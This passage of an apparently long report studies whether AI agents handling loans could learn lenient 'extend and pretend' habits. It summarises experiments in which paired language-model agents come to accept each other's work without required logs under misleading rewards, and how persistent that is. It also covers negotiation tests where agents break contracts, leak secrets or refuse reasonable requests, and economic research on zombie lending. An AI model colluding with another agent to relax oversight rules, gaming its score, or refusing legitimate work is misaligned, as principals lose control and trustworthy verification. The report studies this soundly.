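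The designer could instead penalise every acceptance without a log, whether or not it causes harm. With the original 10-point score, a flat penalty f makes rejection the better choice if 10p − f < 10(1 − p), or f > 20p − 10. This threshold is 7.4 points when p is 87% and never exceeds 10, but somebody has to check whether the log arrived.

### Training agents to keep the rule

Luo and colleagues built that check into the training. Their program compares each agent's messages with its partner's log and uses the result to score the verdict. Accepting without the log loses a point, and rejecting without it scores zero. With the log, a correct verdict gains a point and a wrong one loses a point. This changes only the signal that adjusts the agents' weights, and they still see the original, misleading feedback while they play.

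After 192 training runs of six episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, or one episode in 100. The trained model did its own tasks about as well as before, getting 86.5% correct compared with 87.0% before training. When Luo and colleagues raised the message limit so that logs could get through, the trained model accepted work with a complete log 92.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the untrained model, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

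The training also worked when the agent's partner was untrained. In those pairs, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent paired with another untrained one. A lender could therefore train its own agent without controlling the borrower's. But the untrained partner didn't adopt the trained agent's behavior and still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time.

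That last figure suggests that these agents don't relax the rule to trade favours. If they did, an agent whose partner nearly always rejected its work should have stopped accepting the partner's work. Its behaviour hardly changed, because the points for its own verdict don't depend on what its partner decides. Both agents relax the rule at about the same time because both are under the same pressure. The collusion in Affonso's marketplace likewise needed no reciprocity. By itself, this is evidence that two agents can become lax side by side, with no sign of the threats or rewards that would make forbearance mutual.

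When no log can arrive, the trained agent follows the rule and rejects nearly all of its partner's work, even though 87% of that work is correct. A rejection in the game only loses some points, but a lender that refused every waiver until it had complete information could put sound companies out of business.

### What keeps the habit going

Cahyono asked whether agents that had already become lax would stop once the reason for it was gone. Two agents play with the usual score until both have accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono then saves their whole history and restarts several copies from that point, changing one thing in each. Because the copies share the same history, any difference between them comes from that change or from chance.

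The study used 15 saved histories for each of three models. In this version the agents had only two rounds of 200-character messages. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change after the habit had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
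| Rewards stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never accepted together, so the rewards were necessary to start the habit, but they were much less important for keeping it going. Two of the models kept accepting together at almost the same rate after a notice that rewards had stopped. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell, but in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance.

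More surprisingly, most pairs kept accepting without the log even when each such acceptance carried a 10-point penalty, which is enough to make rejection the better choice at any level of reliability. They had only four episodes to notice the penalty, and in the unexplained version they saw only a lower score. A message naming the violation reduced the rate in all 15 histories for GPT-6-Luna but made much less difference to the other two. If a lender corrected its agent's score halfway through a long relationship, the agent might keep waiving as before.

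The agents may have been copying their own past behaviour, as Kwon and colleagues would predict. Cahyono tested this by cutting some histories off before the first mutual acceptance, when the record consisted mostly of rejections, and then changing the rule to allow summaries. The three models accepted in 29, 30 and 29 of their 30 first verdicts. Copying alone cannot explain why the agents stopped rejecting as soon as the new rule permitted the more profitable choice. They seem to have kept their earlier conclusion that a summary is good enough.

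Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding only if rewards had also stopped. The agent that stayed still accepted work without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini, while the newcomer never did. If rewards continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept such work too. For GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for new pairs. DeepSeek's new pairs always colluded within five episodes, so an experienced partner could not raise that rate. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

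The partner did have some influence. GPT-6-Luna accepted 88% of the time alongside its old partner but 73% alongside a newcomer that kept rejecting, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 56%. Most of the collusion occurred without an open agreement to accept each other's work. Pairs made such an agreement in 4 of DeepSeek's 15 histories, 5 of Gemini's, and none of GPT-6-Luna's.

Wiping both memories ended the habit in every history once rewards had stopped, but the habit could return if rewards continued. Deleting only part of the memory was unreliable. Without its old messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped, while Gemini's rate fell to 45% and DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. The private notes mattered little at this stage, since the rates without them were still 66%, 100% and 90%. An operator that cleared its agent's notes but kept the correspondence with the borrower might therefore see no change.

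The most dependable remedy was to let agents send complete logs, which worked without anyone first having to catch the lax agents or correct their scores. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. The agents that had been accepting summaries now accepted faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

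These results may overstate how persistent the habit is. Cahyono saved only pairs that had become lax within ten episodes, and slower pairs might drop the habit more easily. Persistence also depended on the kind of task. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, telling the agents that rewards had stopped nearly ended the habit, with 1 collusive episode in 25. GPT-6-Luna agents also didn't lie for their partners when an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived. All 60 of their answers were truthful, even though a truthful "no" would take 10 points from their partner.

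### The same feedback in a loan

Loan contracts often require the borrower to deliver full accounts by a set date. Suppose a lender's agent may waive a missed deadline only if it has the complete accounts, and the borrower's agent offers a two-page summary instead. The lender's agent refuses and freezes the credit line. A month later the accounts arrive and show that the company was sound. If 95% of late borrowers are sound, the agent receives this news 95% of the time, perhaps along with a complaint about a lost customer. An agent with a memory could easily conclude that summaries are good enough.

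That conclusion might be right. Suppose a correct decision is worth $640,000 to the lender, the average waiver fee on the $200 million loan described earlier, and wrongly refusing a sound borrower costs the same amount. At 95% reliability, the penalty formula gives 36. Insisting on the accounts is then better only if accepting a summary from an unsound borrower costs more than 37 times $640,000, or about $24 million, which is 12% of the loan. The actual loss could plausibly be higher or lower, so the lender would have to estimate it before judging whether its agent was sensible or lax. A score that records only whether the borrower turned out to be sound leaves out the size of the loss.

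Luo and colleagues treat the growing penalty as a flaw because they assume the agent should always keep the rule, which a lender may not want. If the penalty matches the real loss from a bad waiver, an agent that waives the rule for very reliable borrowers is doing its job, and the forbearance is efficient. But a lender would have reason to insist on the rule if dropping it changed how borrowers behave. A borrower's agent that learned that summaries were enough might stop preparing full accounts or start hiding bad news in the summaries. The 95% would then fall, and a lender's agent that no longer read the accounts would be slow to notice.

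An agent that learned from this feedback would be most lax just before conditions worsened, like a Q-learner trained only in good years. Human lenders show a similar pattern. Bird and colleagues found that enforcement peaked when credit was tightest, although lenders may have other reasons to be strict then.

Both remedies have a counterpart in lending. The lender could obtain figures directly from the borrower's accounting system or bank, so that its agent would not have to choose between a summary and a refusal. It could also train the agent on whether the required accounts had arrived. But Luo and colleagues' method needs a rule that a program can check. A program can check whether the accounts arrived on time, but not whether they are honest or whether a struggling division has a future, and many waiver decisions depend on such questions.

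The game is limited evidence about loans. Its agents send each other messages, so it cannot show that agents would come to relax rules for each other without communicating. Each agent is both worker and reviewer, whereas a lender and a borrower have different powers and different things to lose. The agents exchange no money. Neither gains from doing its own work badly, so the game leaves out the borrower's temptation to exploit a lenient lender.

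Feedback is also slower and less complete in lending than in the game, where an agent learns the truth after every episode, whichever verdict it gave. In lending, an agent may not learn for years whether a waiver was justified, and may never learn whether enforcement was. This could make it even more lenient than the agents in the game, though neither paper tested that.

### Whether negotiating agents serve their principals

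Agents that relax a rule to earn points are pursuing the score they were given, but a lender also needs to know whether its agent would bargain well over the terms of a waiver. The closest large test is in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), where language models acting as buyer and seller in a supply chain bargained over how much the buyer would order and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, much as a borrower knows more than its lender. Unlike the verification game, this test had a profit formula for each side, so Liang and Xu could calculate what each principal gained or lost.

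Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set, where each model bargained against itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement and captured 95.4% of the available profit. The agents took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. Liang and Xu estimated that the extra rounds lost 21 to 34% of the profit, given the costs of delay specified in the instructions.

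Some agents agreed to deals that lost their own side money, even though they were instructed to reject such offers. The weakest group of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group never. Almost all of these deals came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. Buyers made this mistake 5.1% of the time and sellers 1.4%. A seller only had to check that the payment covered its costs, while a buyer had to work out its expected revenue under uncertain demand. A lender's agent deciding whether to grant a waiver faces a calculation like the buyer's, because it must weigh a certain fee against an uncertain loss.

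With current models, arithmetic errors are unlikely to be the main source of costly waivers. Capable models can still give away more than they need to. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the profit, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer was more patient, it got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. In both cases, the agent in the stronger position accepted a more even split. A lender usually has the stronger position after a breach, so a similar habit might cost its shareholders money, although the borrower's shareholders would gain.

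The choice of model also affected how the buyer and seller split the profit. When each model negotiated with itself, buyers kept an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. As a seller against the other two companies' best models, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27%. If a lender and borrower used models from different vendors, the terms might favor one side from the start for reasons unrelated to the loan.

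Patience, which was just a number in the agent's instructions, accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's factors explained. A lender might make its agent more patient to win better terms, but in the loan game this also makes lasting mutual leniency easier to sustain. The supply-chain study could not detect this effect because each negotiation was independent of the others.

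Other tests suggest that agents can fail by being too rigid or too quick to break their word. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) put 13 models in conversations where someone with opposing interests pressed them for secrets or concessions. Nine models harmed their principal in fewer than 20% of the tests, through both leaks and needless refusals. Three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, including ones from the principal. Instructions and training that reduced one kind of failure tended to increase the other. One of the two authors works for a company that sells negotiating agents.

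*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke their negotiated contracts when it was convenient, even when keeping them would have brought larger gains from trade. A borrower's agent that behaved this way would accept a waiver and then withhold the waiver fee. A lender's agent that kept a record of such cases would have good reason to enforce the loan terms at the next breach.

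## Why human lenders roll over bad loans, and what exposes it

Human lenders also renew loans they have little hope of collecting, and economists have found several reasons for this that involve no collusion with the borrower. A lender's agent could be lenient for any of the same reasons, so a long run of waivers between two agents would be weak evidence that they had learned to trade favours.

Banks that count as well capitalised also roll over bad loans. *A Theory of Zombie Lending* (Hu and Varas, 2021) describes First NBC Bank in New Orleans, which counted as well capitalised from 2006 until February 2015. From 2008 on, examiners criticised it for repeatedly renewing troubled loans with little or no repayment, and for making new loans that borrowers used to pay old ones. The bank failed in 2017. The paper also cites an estimate that about 12% of listed companies in 14 advanced economies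 persistently earn less from their operations than they owe in interest.

### Waiting for another lender to take over

A bank may renew a bad loan because it expects someone else to repay it soon. In Hu and Varas's model, nobody knows at first whether a company's project is good or bad. The company can borrow from a bank or from the bond market. The bank and the company gradually learn in private how good the project is. Bond investors charge less than the bank, but they see only how long the company has been borrowing.

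At first the bank closes any project it finds to be bad, which is the right decision because the assets are worth more in a sale than in a failing project. These closures make the companies that keep their loans look safer over time, until bond investors are willing to lend them the money to repay the bank in full. Just before this refinancing, the bank renews every loan, including those it knows are bad.

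An invented example shows why the timing matters. A bank has lent $100 million to a company that it now knows is failing. Closing the company would bring $70 million today. If the bank waits, there is a 10% chance each quarter that the project collapses and the bank recovers only $40 million. If the company survives until it can issue bonds, the bank gets its $100 million back. Leaving interest aside, and with a discount factor of 0.98 per quarter, the value of renewing with n quarters to go is

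V(n) = 0.98 × [0.9 × V(n − 1) + 0.1 × 40], with V(0) = 100

| Quarters until the bond issue | Value of renewing ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 68.9 |

The bank renews if the bond issue is at most four quarters away, and closes the company if it is further off.

Neither principal loses from the renewal. The bank's shareholders get their money back and the company's shareholders keep their company, while the bond investors take over a bad debt. Those investors charge every company of the same age enough to break even on average, so sound companies pay for the bad ones. The forbearance is efficient if we count only the two principals, but it wastes money overall. Two agents with perfectly accurate scores could converge to it.

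The practice limits itself to some extent. If the bank renewed bad loans from the beginning, a long borrowing record would not be evidence of quality, bond investors would not lend cheaply, and the bank would gain nothing by waiting. Bad renewals also begin later if the company can pay the bank only a little for them. The bank then closes some companies even when the two would jointly gain from continuing. But Hu and Varas expect the practice to get worse as loans become easier to sell or bonds easier to issue.

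In their model, a bank that has to pay to investigate a company stops doing so even before the bad renewals begin, because bad news is useful only to a lender that would act on it. Likewise, a lender's agent that had learned to waive every breach would gain nothing by asking for better accounts.

### Protecting money already lent

A lender can favour weak borrowers even when no information is hidden. *Evergreening* (Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez, 2023) assumes that everyone knows how good the company is. The lender's preference in the model arises because one bank already holds the company's old debt and loses it if the company defaults.

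The company compares the value of carrying on with the value of defaulting, which is zero. Better terms on a new loan make carrying on more attractive, so the bank can prevent a default by offering them. If the company carries on, the bank receives

b + b′(β − Q)

Here b is the old debt, and b′ is the amount the company promises to repay on the new loan. Q is what the bank pays today for each dollar of that promise, and β is what each promised dollar is worth to the bank today. When Q is higher than β, the bank loses money on the new loan. It accepts the loss as long as it is smaller than b.

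For example, a company owes its bank $20 million and offers to repay $100 million next year on a new loan. At a β of 0.95, that promise is worth $95 million today. Competing lenders would lend up to that amount, which implies an interest rate of about 5.3%. But the company is weak, and its owners would rather default than carry on with less than $98 million. Only the bank that holds the old debt will lend that much, because it loses $3 million on the new loan but saves $20 million on the old one.

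The weak company therefore pays only 2.0% interest, while a healthier one that would carry on with $95 million pays 5.3%. Companies with more old debt or lower productivity need better terms to keep going, so the bank charges them lower rates as long as the subsidy saves it more than it costs.

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues looked for this in loan records that large US banks file with the Federal Reserve, which include each bank's own estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. They compared banks that lent to the same company, so differences between companies can't explain the results. They found that banks holding a larger share of a distressed company's debt lent it relatively more, at lower interest rates. The pattern held outside a recession, when the banks had plenty of capital. In their model of the whole economy, low-interest renewals raise existing companies' debt and capital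 by 1 to 3% and lower productivity by about 0.25%, partly because weak companies stay in business and keep new ones out.

Here too, the lender's shareholders gain from the leniency, so correcting the agent's score would not end it. An agent scored on the lender's true result should still learn to give a large, shaky borrower better terms than a small, sound one. Someone reading only the loan records could easily mistake this for favouritism.

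### Hiding a loss

In other cases the lender's shareholders do lose, because the person managing the loan has a reason to hide the damage. Hu and Varas describe a model by Rajan (1994) in which loan officers roll over bad loans to protect their short-term reputations. Economists call this signal-jamming, because the officer distorts the results that others use to judge the officer's ability.

Such distortion can persist even when nobody is fooled. Outsiders who expect officers to hide some losses mark down every officer's results. An officer who reported honestly would still get that markdown and would look worse than an equally able colleague who hid losses, so each officer does better by hiding them.

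Of the explanations so far, Rajan's comes closest to describing an AI agent with a badly chosen score, although in it the borrower only has to accept the renewal. A software agent has no career to protect, but a lender that tried several agents and kept the one with the fewest reported losses might select the one that was best at postponing losses.

Banks as a whole can have a similar motive. Regulators require them to hold a minimum amount of capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and each loss a bank records reduces its capital. A bank close to the minimum may prefer to renew a bad loan and hope for a recovery.

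Japan in the 1990s is the classic case. Peek and Rosengren (2005), as summarised by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, found that companies doing badly typically received more credit after the country's stock and property markets collapsed. The increases were also associated with weakly capitalised banks and with close corporate ties between bank and borrower. Those ties may point to an exchange of favours, or a bank closely tied to a company may simply have more to lose from its failure. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) found that the damage spread to healthy firms, which invested less and employed fewer people in industries with more of these struggling borrowers.

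When several banks lend to the same company, it is easier to separate a bank's reluctance to report losses from the company's own troubles. Choudhary and Jain (2021) compared lenders to 2,726 companies in *Corporate stress and bank nonperforming loans*, using Pakistan's register of corporate loans from 2007 to 2012. Banks in the bottom quarter for capital relative to their size were 3.8 percentage points less likely than other lenders to the same company to report its loan as more than 90 days overdue, against an average rate of 17%. Yet their loans were 1.3 points more likely to end in default, against an average of 6%.

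Choudhary and Jain suggest that the delay made the losses worse, since other banks may have acted sooner to recover their money. Their definition of default includes restructured loans as well as write-offs and lawsuits, so some of the difference could reflect another form of leniency. The thinly capitalised banks did not increase their share of lending to distressed companies, so they seem to have hidden old problems without taking on new ones.

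### Two readings of the same property loans

Loans on offices, apartment blocks and other commercial property have been the main test of these ideas in the United States since 2022. Owners usually repay most of the loan in one sum at the due date, by selling the building or borrowing again. Higher interest rates and remote work reduced property values, which made both difficult. Higher rates also lowered the value of the bonds that banks held, so many banks had less capital than their accounts showed. These conditions made banks more likely to extend loans to avoid recording losses, a practice known as "extend and pretend".

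Crosignani and Prazad (2024) concluded in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* that weak banks rolled over bad loans. They used supervisory records from 22 large banks to track pre-2020 loans through 2022 and 2023. They called a loan distressed if the property's income after running costs was lower than when the loan began. They measured a bank's weakness by subtracting its unrecorded losses on bonds and other securities from its capital, then comparing the result with the minimum that regulators required of it.

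They then compared loans on the same type of property in the same postal district, with controls for income, occupancy and interest rate. For distressed loans, a relatively weak bank differed from a relatively strong one in three ways:

- It estimated the chance of default 0.9 percentage points lower, where the average estimate was 4.8%.
- Its loans were 0.5 points less likely to be in default in a given quarter, where the average was 1.8%.
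- It was 0.2 points more likely to extend the loan in a given quarter, where the average was 2.2%.

None of this appeared before 2022. Crosignani and Prazad also estimated that the extensions crowded out about 5% of new commercial mortgages.

In *Pretend or Amend?*, Glancy (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used the same supervisory records and found little sign that banks were extending loans to postpone losses. The paper starts from a model in which the terms of an extension reveal the bank's motive. A bank that wants to postpone a loss has to offer its worst borrowers easy terms, or they will default anyway. A bank that is helping the owner of a sound building through a slow market can ask for something in return, and it asks for the most from weaker borrowers, because their loans are the riskiest to extend.

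A loan is weaker when its debt yield, the property's yearly income as a share of the loan, is lower. If banks were pretending after 2022, we would expect them to have extended more loans, especially those with low debt yields, on easier terms and with worse results. The table compares 2023–2025 with the years before the pandemic.

| | 2016–2019 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maturing loans extended, by value | Around 45% | Just under 50% |
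| Extensions with at least 5% of the loan repaid, weakest quarter of properties | Under 10% | About 20% |
| Extended loans repaid within six quarters | 66% | 58% |
| Other maturing loans repaid over a similar period | 67% | 52% |

Banks extended fewer maturing loans than before the pandemic, measured by number rather than value. Extensions became about 7 percentage points less likely for loans with a debt yield under 8%. Banks also raised the interest margin on extended loans by more than before, and more often obtained a claim on the owner's other assets. Fewer extended loans paid off than before, but other loans deteriorated more, so the decline probably reflects the market as a whole. Extensions of large office loans may have become slightly more common, but banks also became 13 percentage points more likely to demand a repayment in return.

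The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Suppose all banks extend 3% of distressed loans each quarter in calm years, and when trouble comes, strong banks cut this to 2% and weak ones to 2.2%. Comparing weak banks with strong ones would show the weak extending 0.2 percentage points more, the same gap that Crosignani and Prazad found, while comparing each bank over time would show all of them becoming stricter. Both findings would be correct, and pretence would exist but have little effect on the total.

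That cannot be the whole explanation, because Glancy also compared banks with each other, and those closer to their capital requirements did not extend more. But Glancy used the banks' reported capital, whereas Crosignani and Prazad also subtracted losses that many banks did not have to report, so a bank that looked safe by Glancy's measure could look weak by theirs.

The two also define a troubled loan differently. If a building's income falls from $14 million to $12 million a year on a $100 million loan, Crosignani and Prazad count the loan as distressed. But its debt yield is 12%, well above Glancy's cut-off of 8%, and the owner could have good reason to keep paying. The data also cover only about two dozen banks, so comparisons between banks are imprecise.

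Glancy's tests are more informative about whether the extensions lost money, because they examine what banks demanded and whether borrowers later repaid. Crosignani and Prazad's results on default estimates are harder to explain as sensible lending, because weak banks assigned lower risk to similar loans than other banks did. A bank could ask for a repayment and still understate the remaining risk.

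The dispute continues. The abstract of a June 2026 revision of *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* keeps the original conclusion and adds that weak banks gave distressed borrowers payment relief. Glancy did not find such easy terms on average. Both studies cover only the largest banks, whose annual stress tests make it costly to hold risky loans, so smaller banks may behave differently.

Default figures can also be misleadingly low even when no lender is being lenient. *Regional Banks and CRE Risks* (2025) estimated how many commercial property loans would probably cause a loss if the bank sold them today or if they came due at current property values, and found four times as many of these as loans behind on payments. An owner with a low-interest loan from 2020 may easily pay the interest even though the building is now worth less than the debt, and the lender has no decision to make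 until the loan comes due.

A reviewer of agent-managed loans would therefore learn more from the terms of each extension than from the number of extensions. If the agents demand the most from the weakest borrowers, they are probably granting extensions carefully. Easy terms for the weakest borrowers mean that somebody is subsidizing them, but such terms do not prove collusion, because a lender protecting its old loans would also offer them.

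### Leniency with conditions

Direct lenders, which are private credit funds that lend without a bank in between, show how lenient a lender can be while watching its borrowers closely. Most of their borrowers belong to private equity firms, called sponsors, which buy companies largely with debt and then help run them.

In *Are Direct Lenders More Like Banks or Arm's-Length Investors?*, Jang (2024) studied direct lenders using confidential records from a firm that values their loans, covering more than 3,000 companies between 2013 and 2021. Jang read 400 loan agreements and found that 99% of those from direct lenders contained financial covenants. Jang also read the amended contracts of companies that had breached a covenant, and traced what happened to borrowers that defaulted on a covenant or a payment during the pandemic. For comparison, Jang used loans that banks had arranged and then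 sold in part to direct lenders.

| | Direct lenders | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches followed by stricter terms or new equity | 77% | 67% |
| Pandemic defaults: lender deferred payments | 25% | 9% |
| Pandemic defaults: company entered bankruptcy | 3% | 14% |
| Pandemic defaults: sponsor put in new equity | 40% | 23% |

In *Direct Lenders*, Swedroe reports updated figures from an April 2025 version of the study. None of the figures in the table changed by more than three points.

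Direct lenders gave borrowers more time after a breach, but in return they often required regular meetings and tighter limits on cash and earnings. The companies then invested less, borrowed less and sold parts of the business. New equity is especially informative because a sponsor that expected its company to fail would have little reason to put in more money. The new money also takes the first losses if the company fails.

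The 77% is much higher than the 11% of breaches that lenders enforced in Bird and colleagues' study. Part of the gap may come from the data, since Jang had the lenders' own compliance records, while Bird and colleagues inferred breaches from public accounts. The companies, lenders and years also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much stricter direct lenders are.

Repeated dealing seems to have helped. During the pandemic, funds that had worked with a sponsor before gave its companies more credit, at lower interest rates, than other funds lending to the same companies. Direct lenders also later made more loans to sponsors that had put in new equity. This resembles the exchange of favours in the loan game, except that these favours are written into contracts and the main one is cash that protects the lender.

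A similar relationship can also weaken discipline. Haque and Kleymenova (2024) used US supervisory data on large loans and found that companies with private equity sponsors breach covenants more often than comparable companies, but their lenders cut credit less and raise interest margins less after a breach. Haque and Kleymenova attribute this partly to earlier deals between lender and sponsor and partly to sponsors' bargaining power. The records would look the same whether a lender gave way because it trusted the sponsor or because it needed the sponsor's next deal.

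Jang's comparison is also limited because companies were not assigned to lenders at random, although the two groups of distressed borrowers had lost similar shares of their revenue. Bank-arranged loans often have many owners, any of which may refuse a compromise, and this alone could explain some of the extra bankruptcies. The table does not show what the funds' investors earned.

If a borrower's AI agent can offer only fees and punctual interest, it raises the score of the lender's agent without making the loan safer. If it could also offer new equity, extra collateral or early repayment, the lender could reward its own agent for obtaining those and reward it less for fees.

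### Moving the officer

If a loan officer hides bad loans to protect their reputation, the lender can reassign the loans to another officer. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that routinely moved its loan officers between borrowers. Officers reported more bad news when they expected to move soon, because a problem hurts an officer's career more if a successor finds it first. Choudhary and Jain cite the study as evidence that career concerns can lead to zombie lending, and Faria-e-Castro and colleagues cite it to support the claim that officers may evergreen loans when exposure is less likely.

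The improvement came before the handover, from officers who knew that someone would soon look at their work. To see how much the timing of the move can matter, suppose an officer has a bad loan with a 10% chance of recovering each quarter. If it recovers, nobody will ever know about the problem. The officer loses 2 points for reporting the loan, but 6 if a successor finds it.

If the officer moves every three years on a fixed schedule, the officer reports the loan in the last quarter before the move, because waiting would then lose 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points on average. In any earlier quarter the officer does better to wait, since reporting one quarter later loses only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. The officer could therefore hide the loan for almost three years.

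Now let the bank move officers at random, with a one in twelve chance each quarter, so that moves are still three years apart on average. Waiting one more quarter then costs

0.9 × [(1/12 × 6) + (11/12 × 2)] = 2.1

This is more than 2, so the officer reports at once. Uncertainty about the date does the work, without any more moves than before.

An AI agent would not respond to either schedule as a human officer does unless the lender changed how it scored the agent. A human officer's career continues after a move to another desk, but an agent's score normally stops when it hands over the loan. The agent would therefore do best by leaving every loss to its successor, and if it knew the handover date, it would become more lenient as the date approached. To get the same result as with human officers, the lender would have to deduct any losses the successor finds from the outgoing agent's final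 score. It would also have to include such handovers in training, because an agent cannot learn to prepare for a handover if it has never experienced one.

The successor also has to see the loan differently. A new officer has separate judgement and no past decisions to defend. A copy of the old agent with the same weights and memory would reach the same conclusion from the same file. Wiping the copy's memory removes its attachment to earlier decisions, but not any bias it learned in training. An agent from another developer would be more independent, although Cahyono found that newcomers picked up the old habit when it was still rewarded.

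Wiping the memory would also erase the lender's record of which promises the borrower kept, unless the lender first saved those facts where the new agent could read them, but not the old agent's conclusions.

### Inspecting the bank

Reassigning loan officers can reveal bad loans that an officer has hidden from the bank, but not those the bank is hiding from outsiders. In Hu and Varas's model, the bank gains from renewing bad loans because it is waiting for bond investors to take them over. A new officer who found the problem would therefore have good reason to keep quiet. The same applies at a bank that is short of capital.

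Exposing those cases takes an outsider. Bonfim and co-authors (2022) studied on-site inspections of banks in Portugal and found, according to a summary by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, that banks reduced their zombie lending after inspectors visited. An inspection can do this without ending the relationship between the bank and its borrower, so the bank can keep helping companies that are worth helping.

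But an inspector can compare a loan only with the rules and the available evidence. The bank described by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues subsidises a weak company to save its own old loan. It is acting in its shareholders' interest and may have nothing to hide. If inspections reduced that kind of lending, the bank's shareholders could lose money, even if the rest of the economy gained.

AI agents would make some inspections much easier. A lender could copy its agent, remove the history of earlier waivers from the file, and ask the copy to judge the loan as if it were new. Human officers cannot forget their earlier decisions, so it would be impossible to do this with them for every loan in every quarter. If the copy would refuse an extension that the working agent keeps granting, the history of the relationship is affecting the decision.

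The difference would not show whether the effect was harmful, because the working agent might know from experience that this borrower recovers quickly, or it might have learned that waivers are followed by fees. A reviewer would have to look at the company's finances to find out which. Agreement between the two would be no more conclusive, because a faulty model of recoveries would mislead both in the same way. The check would therefore also need an assessment that did not depend on the agent's training, such as a human examiner's review or an outside valuation of the collateral.

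An agent with fixed weights and no memory of an inspection would make the same decision the day after an inspector found its bad loan. Managers at Portuguese banks, by contrast, could read the inspector's findings and expect another visit. To change the agent's behavior, the lender would have to put the finding into the agent's memory or the score used to train it. The agents in Cahyono's experiment responded unevenly even to a message that named the violation.

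## Experiments that could settle the question

As of December 6, 2026, no preprint appears to report an experiment in which reinforcement learners manage both sides of repeated loans. Researchers have trained lending agents alone and have tested language models in short lending games and debt negotiations. Agents were too lenient in some of those tests and too harsh in others.

### The closest tests so far

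*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) is one study in which only the lenders learn. They learn which applicants to accept, while a fixed formula based on ten characteristics determines who defaults. Because the borrowers cannot learn or retaliate, mutual forbearance could not develop between the two sides.

The closest two-sided test is a game called "Loan & Default", which a lender and a borrower play for eight rounds, with or without messages. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 24 games given to 11 language models and 50 people. On a 100-point behaviour score for this game, GPT-5.1 got 91, people averaged 81, and a simple tit-for-tat program got 70.

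The behaviour score averages four measures: how rarely the borrower defaults, how much the lender lends, how much the two earn together, and how consistently the borrower repays. If the last two measures are the same in both cases, lending the maximum with a 30% default rate scores the same as lending 70% of the maximum with no defaults. The score therefore cannot show whether a lender was too generous. The game also has no covenants, waivers or separate principals, and the models do not learn from one game to the next.

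Language models seem too lenient in one-off negotiations over overdue personal debts. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as the collector, with another model as the debtor. The models recovered 87 to 96% of the debt, while two finance professionals recovered 98.5%. Twelve of the 14 also left debtors in worse financial health than the professionals did, so their concessions were badly chosen as well as generous. Adding an agent that reviewed each decision raised one model's index of recovery and speed from 0.74 to 0.84, close to the professionals' 0.87.

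Training can also make a collector firmer. In an example from *Everyone is unique* (2026), an untrained Qwen3-8B conceded too much, while a model trained for debt collection refused to give a discount. The collectors in these tests had no past or future dealings with the debtor, so their leniency came from the model rather than a relationship.

Language models were much harsher when several of them lent to the same borrower. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), Fu, Xu and Ren simulated a borrower with eight lenders, whose loans fell due in four waves over seven rounds. The borrower could pay everyone if enough lenders waited for its assets to mature. The lenders could not communicate, and the borrower failed in 29 of 35 runs, 26 times before its first assets matured. When the borrower could ask lenders to sign an unpaid agreement to wait, it survived in 22 of 35 runs,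 compared with 6 of 35 without that option.

Each of those lenders had reason to fear that the others would collect their money first. A single lender has no such rivals, so an experiment on mutual forbearance should begin with one lender and add more later.

### A proposed loan market

Nobody has run the following experiment, and its figures are invented. Each simulated company owes $100 million and normally earns $30 million a year. A covenant caps its debt at four times yearly earnings, so the company is in breach when reported earnings fall below $25 million. Some companies in breach are sound and usually recover, while others are failing and keep shrinking. The borrower's agent knows the true cash flow, but the lender's agent sees only reported earnings, which are a quarter old and contain random errors.

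Both agents move at the same time each quarter:

| | Lender's agent | Borrower's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Debt ratio in three bands, whether the loan is due, any recent waiver, both agents' last moves | The same, plus true cash flow |
| Chooses | Waive or enforce; at the due date, roll over or collect | Pay the fee and keep cash in the company, or withhold the fee and move cash out |
| Proxy reward | Interest and fees, minus a charge for each default recorded that quarter | Cash in hand, open credit lines and quarters without default |
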